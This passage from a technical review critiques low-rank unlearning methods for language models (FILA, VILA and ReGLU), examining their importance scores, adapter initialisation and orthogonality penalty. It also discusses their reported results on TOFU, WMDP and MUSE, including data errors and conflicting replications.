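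A toy case shows what the correction does to individual weights. The last two columns are alternative scores that Kim and colleagues also tested.

| Gradients on the forget examples | Average square (FILA) | Variance (VILA) | Size of the mean | Mean size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

FILA gives these two weights the same score. VILA gives the weight with gradients 2, 2, 2 a score of zero, although it seems more useful for forgetting. Increasing it by a small δ raises the loss on every example by about 2δ. The same change to the other weight raises the loss on one example and lowers it on the other, so the average loss barely changes.

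The statistical argument shows that FILA's score is not a variance, but not that unlearning needs one. A possible reason to use the variance is that gradients agree when examples share a format or style, and differ where the examples contain different facts. However, dividing by the retain-set score is already meant to correct for that agreement, since retained questions in the same format should produce it too.

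### Testing the mean as an importance score

Kim and colleagues tested this with two alternatives. ExpILA divides the size of the mean gradient on the forget set by the same quantity on the retain set. AbsILA takes the same ratio but averages the sizes of the gradients, ignoring their signs.

Each combination of loss and initialisation got the same number of random hyperparameter trials. The chosen checkpoint was the one with the best forgetting score among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility. The table gives log forget quality on TOFU, averaged over the three forget-set sizes. These averages come from the individual scores, because several of the published average gains don't match the rows they summarise.

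| Model | Loss | FILA | ExpILA | AbsILA | VILA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5B | GD | −8.75 | −7.45 | −7.35 | −7.32 |
| Phi-1.5B | NPO | −5.70 | −6.00 | −5.59 | −5.55 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | −3.12 | −3.27 | −3.31 | −1.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | GD | −11.03 | −7.31 | −6.99 | −1.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | −8.51 | −6.31 | −6.32 | −3.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | −1.57 | −0.57 | −0.34 | −0.62 |

VILA's scores for Phi with NPO (−2.17, −5.17 and −9.30 for the three sizes) come from the main results. In the published comparison with ExpILA and AbsILA, that row instead repeats VILA's IHL scores (−1.85, −1.17 and −0.83), almost certainly because of a copying error. Those scores make VILA look far better than the alternatives with NPO, when it was about level with AbsILA.

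Kim and colleagues conclude that the variance correction is essential when the forget set is large. The results for Llama with GD and for Phi with IHL support this conclusion. The results for Llama with IHL, the combination that gave the best forgetting, do not, because AbsILA beat VILA at every forget-set size and ExpILA beat it at the two larger sizes.

VILA uses only the variance part of the squared gradient, and ExpILA uses only the mean part, which VILA discards. On Llama, both did better than FILA, which combines the two. That would be surprising if the scores worked mainly by finding the right weights.

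ExpILA may be a poor test of the mean. At an exact minimum with a 10% forget set, the mean gradient on the retain set is −1/9 of the mean gradient on the forget set, so ExpILA's ratio is 9 for every weight and the adapter would start with the same directions as PiSSA's. Real fine-tuning stops short of an exact minimum, so the ratios would vary, but not necessarily in a useful way. A fairer test would divide the squared mean on the forget set by the variance on the retain set. Kim and colleagues did not include that version or PiSSA itself.

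### Estimating the scores from adapter gradients

To avoid computing gradients for the full matrix W, VILA attaches a temporary adapter and fills both of its factors, B₀ and A₀, with small random values. (If B₀ were zero, as in a standard adapter, A would have no gradient.) It computes the gradients of B and A on the forget set and the retain set, without training, and takes the variance of every entry. For a d by k matrix W, this gives a d by r matrix V_B and an r by k matrix V_A. Their product has the same shape as W, and VILA uses it as the estimated variance:

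variance for weight (i, j) ≈ Σ_k V_B(i, k) · V_A(k, j)

The ratio of the forget-set estimate to the retain-set estimate then takes the place of FILA's importance scores.

The theorem behind this starts from a trained adapter, (B₀ + ΔB)(A₀ + ΔA), and keeps only the product of the two updates, ΔBΔA. If the entries of ΔB and ΔA are all independent with zero mean, the variance of each entry of this product equals the sum above. Each of these steps is open to question.

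Multiplying out the brackets also gives ΔB·A₀ and B₀·ΔA. Both are first-order in the size of the update, while ΔBΔA is second-order, so for a small step ΔBΔA is normally the term to drop. Kim and colleagues instead keep it and drop the first-order terms, citing measured norms of about 40 for each first-order term on the forget set and 688,128 for ΔBΔA. But they appear to use raw gradients as the updates, which amounts to a learning rate of 1. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10^−5, within the range they searched for TOFU, the norms would be about 0.0004 for each first-order term and 0.00007 for ΔBΔA.

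**Independence.** If G is the gradient for W, then B's gradient is GA₀ᵀ and A's is B₀ᵀG, so a text that produces a large G tends to make both large. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient entries look Gaussian and that their covariances are close to zero, but this does not make them independent. Suppose one text gives gradients of ±1 in both B and A, and another gives ±3 in both, with the signs independent. The covariance is zero, but the variance of the product is 41, while the product of the variances is 25.

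**Zero means.** VILA exists because gradients on a forget set can have a non-zero mean, yet the theorem needs the means of the adapter gradients to be negligible. For independent X and Y with means m_X and m_Y, the full formula is

Var(XY) = Var(X)Var(Y) + Var(X)m_Y² + Var(Y)m_X²

If both means are 2 and both variances are 1, the correct value is 9, whereas VILA's estimate is 1. Kim and colleagues concede that the squared means, at roughly 0.01 to 0.1, are "not strictly negligible", but defend the assumption because it saves computation. Their code subtracts the squared means when computing V_B and V_A, which they say improved results significantly, but this does not restore the two missing terms. If the squared means were tiny compared with the variances, the correction that motivates VILA would change very little.

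Averaged over the random values in A₀, each entry in row i of V_B is proportional to the total gradient variance in row i of W, and each entry in column j of V_A is proportional to the total in column j. VILA's estimate for weight (i, j) is therefore, on average, proportional to the product of these two totals. It can be used to identify important rows and columns, but not individual important weights. For example, if the true variances are 4 on the diagonal of a 2 by 2 matrix and 0 elsewhere, all four estimates are the same on average.

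This matters less than it might seem, because FILA's closed-form solution uses only one weight per row. If VILA uses that solution too, the column totals multiply every row weight by the same number, so the relative weights depend only on each row's total on the forget set divided by its total on the retain set. VILA's estimate would then avoid FILA's problem of one extreme ratio dominating a row.

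By the same calculation, the standard deviation σ of the random values should cancel out of the ratio, but in practice it strongly affected the results. In a test on Phi with IHL, log forget quality was −2.02 at σ = 0.05 and −9.54 at σ = 0.10, and the run failed at σ = 0.01. Kim and colleagues justify ignoring B₀ and A₀ by giving them a variance of 10^−4 to 10^−6, or a σ of 0.01 to 0.001, but the settings that worked best lie outside that range. Larger random values also alter the model whose gradients VILA measures.

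### Results on the three benchmarks

On TOFU, Kim and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for five epochs. The table gives log forget quality, for which the usual threshold is about −1.3. "Default" means standard LoRA initialisation.

| Model | Loss | Start | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5B | GD | Default | −2.52 | −11.18 | −14.43 |
| Phi-1.5B | GD | FILA | −2.17 | −10.23 | −13.84 |
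| Phi-1.5B | GD | VILA | −1.54 | −9.61 | −10.80 |
| Phi-1.5B | NPO | Default | −2.52 | −7.89 | −10.03 |
| Phi-1.5B | NPO | FILA | −2.17 | −6.09 | −8.83 |
| Phi-1.5B | NPO | VILA | −2.17 | −5.17 | −9.30 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | Default | −2.52 | −10.23 | −14.13 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | FILA | −2.17 | −5.40 | −1.79 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | VILA | −1.85 | −1.17 | −0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | GD | Default | −3.30 | −9.92 | −16.61 |
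| Llama-2-7B | GD | FILA | −3.30 | −12.53 | −17.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | GD | VILA | −2.17 | −1.40 | −1.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | Default | −3.30 | −13.59 | −13.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | FILA | −3.30 | −11.18 | −11.06 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | VILA | −1.54 | −4.32 | −4.59 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | Default | −3.30 | −12.53 | −7.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | FILA | −3.30 | −0.95 | −0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | VILA | −1.27 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

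VILA beat FILA in 16 of the 18 comparisons and passed the test in six, against two for FILA and none for the default start. Its advantage was small where FILA already worked well, as with IHL on the two larger forget sets for Llama. It was largest for Llama with GD, where VILA reached −1.18 and FILA −17.27, close to the original model's −19.31. Cha and colleagues had found that GD with FILA destroyed their TOFU models. The 95% rule, which applied to both methods, excludes such runs, so FILA's score must come from a run mild enough to leave the model mostly intact.

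The scores for the smallest forget set are coarse because, with 40 questions, the largest gap between the two curves in the statistical test can only be a multiple of 1/40. Scores of −1.85 and −2.17 correspond to gaps of 14/40 and 15/40, so VILA's lead over FILA on Phi with IHL is the smallest possible.

The selection procedure also makes all the scores optimistic. With 15 trials and an evaluation after each epoch, every entry is the best of up to 75 checkpoints, and the choice depends on the retrained model. The tables give one score per setting, with no spread over random seeds. The variation could be large, since Xiao and colleagues got much lower scores for VILA when they reran it under the same 95% rule. *BLADE* (2026), another paper on low-rank unlearning, gives means and standard deviations over five seeds for its TOFU experiments.

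Kim and colleagues measured Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP and used rank-16 adapters on ICLM for MUSE Books. Both models have 7 billion parameters. The MUSE figures are gaps from the retrained model's score, so lower is better.

| Loss | Start | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MUSE verbatim gap | MUSE knowledge gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | Original model | 64 | 44 | 85.5 | 30.5 |
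| GD | Default | 55 | 44 | 84.7 | 17.0 |
| GD | FILA | 61 | 44 | 85.4 | 17.0 |
| GD | VILA | 37 | 43 | 66.4 | 16.5 |
| NPO | Default | 57 | 44 | 14.3 | 0.3 |
| NPO | FILA | 61 | 43 | 85.0 | 12.0 |
| NPO | VILA | 35 | 43 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| IHL | Default | 60 | 40 | 85.4 | 14.9 |
| IHL | FILA | 61 | 39 | 85.4 | 16.7 |
| IHL | VILA | 48 | 41 | 14.2 | 1.8 |

VILA removed much more biosecurity knowledge than the other initialisations did, but almost no cybersecurity knowledge, a difference that the average of the two subjects doesn't show. With IHL, VILA's cybersecurity accuracy was slightly higher, and therefore worse, than FILA's.

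On MUSE, FILA left the model able to reproduce the books almost as well as before. Kim and colleagues explain that FILA settings strong enough to forget the books also reduced knowledge of the retain set too far. VILA came closest to the retrained model with the NPO loss. The default initialisation had a smaller knowledge gap with NPO, but its answers were often just blanks and punctuation. Because the retrained model still scores above zero on verbatim reproduction, the default's verbatim gap of 14.3 may mean that it reproduced less text than the retrained model. VILA with IHL has nearly the same verbatim gap, and we can't tell from the gap alone whether it reproduced more or less text than the retrained model.

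The MUSE runs lasted only two epochs because Kim and colleagues argue that unlearning should not process more text than retraining. The forget set has about 1.1 million tokens, and retraining for five epochs on the half-million-token retain set processes only 2.5 million tokens.

### Separating the correction from the approximation

Kim and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on Phi. The correction alone uses full gradients, and the approximation alone estimates FILA's uncorrected scores from adapter gradients. These are averages over the three forget-set sizes:

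| Loss | FILA | Correction only | Approximation only | Both (VILA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GD | −8.75 | −6.81 | −8.44 | −7.32 |
| NPO | −5.70 | −4.68 | −6.02 | −5.55 |
| IHL | −3.12 | −0.95 | −2.30 | −1.28 |

Most of the gain comes from the correction, and the approximation mainly saves computation. Adding the approximation to the correction worsened the average by 0.3 to 0.9 for every loss. The correction alone beat ExpILA and AbsILA on average with all three losses, which is the best evidence for using the variance. There is no matching test on Llama, where VILA improved results most and the mean-based scores were strongest.

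The approximation helped a little with GD and IHL. Its sums over whole rows may be more stable than FILA's ratios of single weights. It also multiplies two ratios, which changes the overall size of the row weights and therefore the balance between A and B in the starting adapter. This can act like a change in learning rate, although the hyperparameter search should compensate for some of it.

Another test suggests that most layers don't need importance scores. Kim and colleagues ranked Llama's layers by average importance and applied the scores only to the top quarter. When forgetting 10% of the authors, log forget quality was −0.23 with GD, against −1.18 when every layer used the scores. It also improved with IHL (−0.01 against −0.40) and NPO (−3.94 against −4.59). They take this to suggest that VILA identifies the layers that matter most. A random quarter of the layers would have been a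 useful comparison.

### Time and storage

The savings are much easier to establish than the gains in forgetting. The times below include both initialisation and unlearning, for Llama-2-7B on TOFU.

| Method | GPU hours, forget 1% | GPU hours, forget 5% | GPU hours, forget 10% | Storage for scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.08 | – |
| FILA | 0.27 | 1.27 | 9.22 | 25 GB |
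| VILA | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.3 GB |

Kim and colleagues describe VILA in their abstract as up to 40 times faster. The whole procedure is about 26 times faster at 10%. The ratio rises to 38 after subtracting the 0.12 hours they give for the unlearning itself, so the figure of 40 seems to refer to computing the importance scores. The storage figures differ by a factor of about 83, which they round up to 100.

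FILA's 9.22 hours may be due more to its code than to the method. Going from 5% to 10% of the authors doubles the number of forget-set questions, but scoring takes 7.5 times as long. If the time had only doubled, scoring would have taken about 2.4 hours. Xiao and colleagues found a similar jump in their own timings, from 3.13 to 23.32 hours, while VILA took 0.81 hours at 10%.

Computing full gradients cannot explain all of FILA's running time, because retraining presumably needs them too, for 3,600 questions over several epochs, and takes only 2.08 hours. Processing texts one at a time, or moving very large score files in and out of memory, could explain the rest. A better implementation might make FILA faster than retraining, though probably still much slower than VILA.

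FILA takes more GPU hours than retraining here only because retraining for TOFU means repeating a short fine-tuning run. For text that a model learned in pretraining, nine GPU hours would be a tiny fraction of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

### What the 95% rule shows about retained knowledge

Kim and colleagues leave retained scores out of their main tables because every selected model kept at least 95% of the original's utility. Using this threshold has a clear advantage over comparing models after a fixed number of epochs, because a method can't score well by destroying the model. But it treats a model that lost 4% of its utility the same as one that lost none, so the main tables can't show whether VILA preserves more knowledge than FILA.

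The rule is also only as reliable as the utility score. In the LoKU run where Phi lost about half of what it had learned about the retained authors, the model still kept 98% of its utility, so the run would pass.

One extra experiment in the appendix used a random 10% of TOFU's questions as the forget set, instead of all the questions about certain authors. Kim and colleagues expected the correction to matter less in this case, since a random sample resembles the full dataset. They used IHL and computed the corrected importance scores from full gradients. Both measures below combine ROUGE and answer probability.

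| Start | Llama: utility | Llama: forget-set score (lower is better) | Phi: utility | Phi: forget-set score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| FILA | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Corrected scores | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

FILA and the corrected version were almost equal on both measures, as the theory predicted. This is weak support, because the mean gradient's distance from zero was not measured in either kind of forget set. TOFU's usual forget sets also resemble the rest of the data in style, since GPT-4 wrote all of the questions.

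The only other retention scores are in plots of Llama's forget quality and utility during training on the standard TOFU task. Kim and colleagues report that VILA kept utility higher than FILA did, while forget quality with IHL was about the same for both. The plots use TOFU's aggregate utility, which combines results on the retained authors, where LoKU did most of its damage on Phi, with results on real authors and world facts.

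## ReGLU: choosing the subspace from the model's representations

FILA and VILA both start by scoring individual weights. In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues argued that even accurate scores would separate the forget set from the retain set poorly, because a single weight often helps represent many concepts. Their method, ReGLU (Representation-Guided Low-rank Unlearning), instead finds directions in which each layer's outputs vary a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set, and builds the starting adapter from them. During training, a penalty discourages the adapter from changing the outputs along the directions that are most prominent on the retain set.

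### The superposition objection

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a combination of many neurons. Each weight therefore contributes to many concepts. A weight that matters for an author the model should forget then probably matters for retained authors too, so no ranking of weights will separate the two groups of authors.

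Suppose a layer has two outputs. On forget-set texts they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and on retain-set texts (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each output has an average square of 1 on both sets, so scoring each output separately by this average gives the same result for both sets. But the forget-set outputs vary along the diagonal (1, 1), while the retain-set outputs have no component in that direction. FILA scores gradients, not outputs, but it also produces one number per output, so it could miss a diagonal direction in the same way.

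Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that FILA and VILA fall short because of superposition, but they don't measure how many concepts a weight serves. Their indirect evidence is that, at the start of training, ReGLU's adapter responds more strongly to the forget set, relative to the retain set, than FILA's or VILA's does. Since ReGLU picks its directions for almost exactly this property, the result mostly confirms that the calculation works.

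They also assume that directions are easier to separate than weights, but superposition limits how well directions can be separated too. If three concepts share two dimensions, their directions might lie 120 degrees apart. If one concept is to be forgotten and the other two retained, every direction in that plane overlaps with at least one retained concept. The forgotten concept's direction captures a quarter of each retained concept's variance.

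Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found mixed evidence on the objection in *LACUNA*, a test where the storage locations are known. They trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters so that personal details of invented people were stored in chosen weights. They split the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three retained, and texts about each group could update only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights. The existing unlearning methods they tested mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient method that was given the right weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

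Forget-set and retain-set details were stored in different weights here, so shared storage can't explain why the methods missed the right weights. Those weights are evidently hard to find even when the sets are stored separately. However, Boglioni and colleagues imposed the separation during training, and ordinary training may not produce it. They cite earlier work in which attribution methods picked out largely the same neurons for different memorised sequences, which supports the superposition objection. Their test would also be hard for any adapter, since a low-rank update changes whole rows and columns and can't target a random scatter of single weights.

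### Choosing the directions

ReGLU takes its initialisation from *SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuning method that is meant to let an adapter learn a new task without damaging what the model already knows. ReGLU puts the forget set in place of the new task and the retain set in place of the existing knowledge.

The developer runs a small sample of each set through the original model and records the output h = Wx of every layer that will get an adapter. Averaging the products hhᵀ gives one matrix for each set:

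C_F = average of hhᵀ over the forget set

C_R = average of hhᵀ over the retain set

For a direction q of length 1, qᵀC_F q is the average squared size of the forget-set outputs along q. Both papers call these covariance matrices, although they don't subtract the average output, so a component that every text shares also counts as variance. ReGLU then takes a weighted difference:

C_Δ = (1 − β)C_F − βC_R

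Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much retain-set variance counts against a direction (it is unrelated to the β in NPO). The r eigenvectors of C_Δ with the largest eigenvalues are the r perpendicular directions with the highest total score, and they become the columns of a matrix Q.

Suppose there are two candidate directions. The forget set has variance 4 along the first and 5 along the second, the retain set has variance 1 and 10, and β is 0.3. The scores are

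first direction: 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5

second direction: 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5

A rank-1 adapter gets the first direction, although the second carries more forget-set variance. The second would win only if β were below 0.1.

FILA's ratio can become huge when a weight barely matters to either set, and taking a difference avoids this. But the difference favours directions with large outputs. For example, a third direction, common to all text and with variance 100 on both sets, would score 40 at β = 0.3. That beats the other two, although it doesn't distinguish the sets at all. At β = 0.5 it would score zero, and the first direction would score highest again. Any β below 0.5 favours shared directions in this way.

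Xiao and colleagues also prove that the sample matrices approach the true ones as the sample grows, and that the chosen directions are stable if the sampling error is smaller than the gap between the last eigenvalue chosen and the next one. Their bound on the error is too loose to guarantee stability here. The 32nd eigenvalue of C_F can't exceed M²/32, or about 0.03M², where M is the largest possible length of an output. With 400 independent examples and a layer of 4,096 outputs, the error bound is about 0.29M² at 95% confidence. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

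### What the starting adapter contains

The adapter starts with B = Q and A = QᵀW. For any input x, the adapter's output is then

BAx = QQᵀWx = QQᵀh

This is the part of the layer's normal output that lies along the chosen directions. ReGLU subtracts BA from W and freezes the remainder, as FILA does, so the layer should initially compute exactly what it did before.

With the published settings, the layer may not start with its original weights W. Xiao and colleagues set α to 2r, so LoRA's scaling factor α/r multiplies BA by 2, but their algorithm subtracts BA from W only once. If the algorithm is implemented as written, the layer starts as W − BA + 2BA = W + BA, which doubles its outputs along the chosen directions before any training. The code may correct for this, for example by halving A, but they don't mention a correction.

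They state a theorem that this start is optimal for the following goal, where ΔW is the change to the weights:

maximise (1 − β) · average of |ΔWx|² over the forget set − β · average of |ΔWx|² over the retain set

This objective has no maximum over all possible updates, because doubling an update with a positive value quadruples the value. The proof covers only updates of the form ΔW = ΠW, where Π is a projection onto an r-dimensional subspace, and the top eigenvectors of C_Δ are the best choice within that class. Luo and colleagues claimed only this, since they defined the objective over subspaces from the start.

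Outside that class, the stated goal gives no reason to prefer one output direction over another. A rank-one update uvᵀ, with u of length 1, changes the output for x by (v·x)u. The squared length of this change is (v·x)², which depends on v, the input direction that the update responds to, but not on u. ReGLU chooses output directions and influences the input directions only indirectly, through A = QᵀW, whereas null-space methods restrict the input directions directly.

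The starting BA also doesn't change the model, because the frozen base cancels it. The theorem describes the adapter before training, but the first gradient step can take it outside the chosen subspace. That step is again −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG). Its first term can point in any output direction, although its second stays within the span of Q.

The initialisation may still influence the result. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, then asked it 330 malicious questions. With standard LoRA, 2.4% of the answers got the worst harmfulness rating. With their initialisation at β = 0.9, none did, and the summaries scored slightly higher (51.7 against 50.3). The difference in worst-rated answers is eight in a single run, but the training included no safety data, so nothing else protected the retained behaviour.

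### The orthogonality penalty

ReGLU's second component acts throughout training. For each layer, it takes the 128 directions in which the retain-set outputs are largest and makes them the columns of a matrix P, which stays fixed. The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of B and the columns of P:

L_orth = ‖BᵀP‖²

The adapter's output is always a combination of the columns of B. If they are all perpendicular to P, the adapter can't write anything to those 128 directions. The full objective is

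L_forget + L_retain + λL_orth

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A retain loss is computed from the model's final predictions on particular texts. It can allow a change that later layers cancel, but it misses damage that doesn't show up on those texts. The penalty needs no text once P is computed, and it applies to each layer separately. But it depends only on the direction of the adapter's output, not on which inputs produce it. An adapter could therefore satisfy the penalty and still change retained outputs a lot in the thousands of directions outside P. It would also be penalised for changing forget-set outputs along P, even if retained texts were unaffected.

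The penalty also depends on how the magnitude of the product BA is split between B and A. Halving B and doubling A leaves the model unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter.

A bigger problem is that the penalty applies to the whole adapter, although only the adapter's change from its initial value alters the model. Let p be one of the retain-set directions and n a direction perpendicular to it, and suppose a rank-1 adapter starts with q = 0.6p + 0.8n. When the layer's normal output is p, the adapter supplies 0.36p + 0.48n and the frozen base supplies 0.64p − 0.48n. If the penalty removes the p component from B, the adapter supplies only 0.48n and the layer outputs 0.64p, losing 36% of an output the model was meant to keep. The retain loss can counteract this, and the problem doesn't arise if Q and P start out perpendicular, which the initialisation encourages but doesn't guarantee. Penalising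 the change in BA instead would avoid the problem altogether.

Xiao and colleagues measured how close to perpendicular B was to the retain-set directions on Llama-2-7B, in the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors. A score of 1 means fully perpendicular. ReGLU scored 0.87, VILA 0.82 and FILA 0.70. Without the penalty, ReGLU scored 0.82, so its initialisation alone did no better than VILA's on this measure.

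These scores can't come from the paper's stated formula, one minus the average squared cosine over all pairs of columns. The squared cosines between one column of B and the 128 mutually perpendicular columns of P add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/128 and the score can't fall below 0.99. The reported scores probably use the sum for each column of B instead of the average. If so, 13% of the squared length of ReGLU's columns lay in the retain-set subspace, against 18% for VILA and 30% for FILA. A random direction in a layer with 4,096 outputs would have about 3% there, so even ReGLU's adapter overlapped with the retain-set subspace more than a random one would.

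### Results on TOFU and WMDP

Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU with gradient difference (GD) and the inverted hinge loss (IHL), using rank-32 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix. The table gives log forget quality on TOFU.

| Model | Loss | Start | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5B | – | Original model | −2.5 | −11.5 | −16.9 |
| Phi-1.5B | GD | Default | −2.5 | −11.2 | −17.3 |
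| Phi-1.5B | GD | FILA | −1.8 | −8.7 | −11.9 |
| Phi-1.5B | GD | VILA | −2.5 | −10.9 | −14.4 |
| Phi-1.5B | GD | ReGLU | −0.8 | −9.9 | −11.2 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | Default | −1.3 | −11.5 | −12.4 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | FILA | −2.5 | −9.3 | −10.3 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | VILA | −2.9 | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| Phi-1.5B | IHL | ReGLU | −0.1 | −5.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | – | Original model | −2.9 | −14.0 | −16.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | GD | Default | −3.3 | −13.2 | −13.8 |
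| Llama-2-7B | GD | FILA | −1.3 | −11.2 | −16.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | GD | VILA | −2.5 | −13.6 | −14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | GD | ReGLU | −0.6 | −12.9 | −13.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | Default | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | FILA | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | VILA | −2.5 | −8.2 | −11.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | IHL | ReGLU | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 |

ReGLU had the best score in ten of the twelve comparisons. FILA beat it in the other two, which used GD at 5% on each model. ReGLU clearly passed the usual threshold of −1.3 in all four comparisons with small forget sets, but in only one with a larger set, Llama with IHL at 10%. With GD on the larger forget sets, ReGLU forgot little on either model.

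Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that ReGLU also maintains higher utility. They don't report utility scores for the chosen models, only that each had to keep at least 95% of the original model's utility.

The next table gives accuracy (%) on WMDP for Zephyr-7B, where lower is better. It includes ReGLU's initialisation and penalty tested separately.

| Method | Biosecurity, GD | Cybersecurity, GD | Average, GD | Biosecurity, IHL | Cybersecurity, IHL | Average, IHL |
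| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.5 | 54.6 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 54.6 |
| Default start | 58.0 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 54.9 | 39.5 | 47.2 |
| FILA | 59.1 | 41.3 | 50.2 | 60.6 | 37.0 | 48.8 |
| VILA | 49.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 63.6 | 38.4 | 51.0 |
| ReGLU's start only | 54.0 | 25.8 | 39.9 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 44.0 |
| ReGLU's penalty only | 44.6 | 36.1 | 40.4 | 54.0 | 36.1 | 45.0 |
| ReGLU | 41.8 | 28.4 | 35.1 | 49.7 | 33.1 | 41.4 |

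The penalty is meant to protect retained knowledge, but it also improves forgetting, probably because of the selection rule. If the penalty reduces side effects, a run that unlearns more strongly can still keep 95% of the original MMLU score and be selected.

With GD, the initialisation helped most in cybersecurity and the penalty most in biosecurity. Adding the penalty to the initialisation made cybersecurity forgetting slightly worse. On average, the gains from the two components were roughly additive, although Xiao and colleagues describe a strong synergy. With GD, the initialisation alone gained 7.8 points, the penalty alone 7.3 and both together 12.6. With IHL, the gains were 3.2, 2.2 and 5.8.

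The best settings for ReGLU also differed by subject. With GD, the learning rate was 10^−5 for biosecurity and 3 × 10^−5 for cybersecurity. The average of 35.1% therefore combines two runs and isn't the result of one model that had forgotten both subjects.

Higher rank improved forgetting on TOFU. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, log forget quality rose from −3.3 at rank 8 to −2.8 at rank 16 and −1.4 at rank 32. On WMDP cybersecurity, where lower accuracy means better forgetting, accuracy fell from 30.5% at rank 8 to 27.9% at rank 16, but was 28.4% at rank 32.

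Xiao and colleagues report that β works best at 0.3. On WMDP, accuracy was 38.2% at 0.1, 30.1% at 0.3 and 36.6% at 0.5. On TOFU, the scores at those three values were nearly the same (−2.2, −2.1 and −2.3), and larger values of β did worse (−3.5 and −3.6). In the main TOFU search, they tried only 0.5 and 0.7, not the 0.3 they recommend.

The good result at 0.3 doesn't fit easily with the idea that the initialisation works by isolating the forget set, since this value still rewards directions that the forget and retain sets share. Large outputs on the forget set may matter more than separation, with the retain loss and the penalty protecting retained knowledge. Initialising Q with random perpendicular columns and keeping A = QᵀW would test this, because it would preserve the adapter's form but remove the choice of directions. The ablation compares ReGLU's initialisation only with the default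 one, which differs in both form and directions.

### Initialisation time

ReGLU needs no gradients to choose its directions, only a forward pass through the model and an eigenvector calculation for each layer. The eigenvector calculation takes most of the time, and its cost doesn't depend on the size of the forget set. On Llama-2-7B, the times in GPU hours were:

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
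| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FILA | 0.71 | 3.13 | 23.32 |
| VILA | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| ReGLU, full calculation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ReGLU, randomised SVD | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Randomised SVD saves time by approximating only the strongest directions. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 it took 0.19 to 0.29 hours. But SVD ranks directions by absolute size, and C_Δ can have large negative eigenvalues. In the two-direction example with β = 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and −2.5, so a plain SVD of C_Δ would rank the second direction first, although the adapter should avoid it most. Xiao and colleagues don't compare how well the model forgets under the full and randomised calculations.

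### The same methods with different scores

Kim and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both ran FILA and VILA on TOFU with the same base models and losses, but got very different results. These are their log forget quality scores for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 10% of the authors:

| Loss | Start | Kim and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | Original model | −19.31 | −16.9 |
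| GD | Default | −16.61 | −13.8 |
| GD | FILA | −17.27 | −16.6 |
| GD | VILA | −1.18 | −14.7 |
| IHL | Default | −7.70 | −16.6 |
| IHL | FILA | −0.47 | −7.5 |
| IHL | VILA | −0.40 | −11.1 |

The original models' scores differ between the papers, so the two teams must have used different fine-tuned models or different retrained ones for comparison, but this difference is too small to explain much of the conflict. With 400 questions, the scores of −19.31 and −16.9 correspond to largest gaps of about 0.34 and 0.31 between the two truth-ratio curves. For IHL with FILA, the gaps are 0.07 in one paper and 0.21 in the other, and for IHL with VILA they are 0.06 and 0.26.

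The searches differed more. Kim and colleagues used rank 8 and gave every method 15 random trials, with learning rates from 10^−6 to 2 × 10^−4 and retain-loss weights from 0.5 to 2. Xiao and colleagues used rank 32, fixed the retain-loss weight at 1, and tried three learning rates on Llama. For ReGLU they also tried two values each of λ and β, for 12 runs in total. FILA and VILA have neither setting, so the same grid would give them only three runs each. Picking the best of 12 runs rather than three favours ReGLU even if the methods are equally good.

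Changing only the rank can shift FILA's score by about as much as the two papers' results differ. In Cha and colleagues' runs, which all used the same learning rate, IHL with FILA ranged from −0.5 at rank 4 to −9.1 at rank 16 on this task.

The choice of checkpoint could have a similar effect, because forget quality can peak partway through training and then collapse. Kim and colleagues evaluated after every epoch, so they could catch the peak. Xiao and colleagues don't say how often they evaluated on TOFU. In the main text they apply the 95% rule to both benchmarks, but in the appendix they say only that the chosen TOFU checkpoint gave a favourable trade-off between forgetting and utility.

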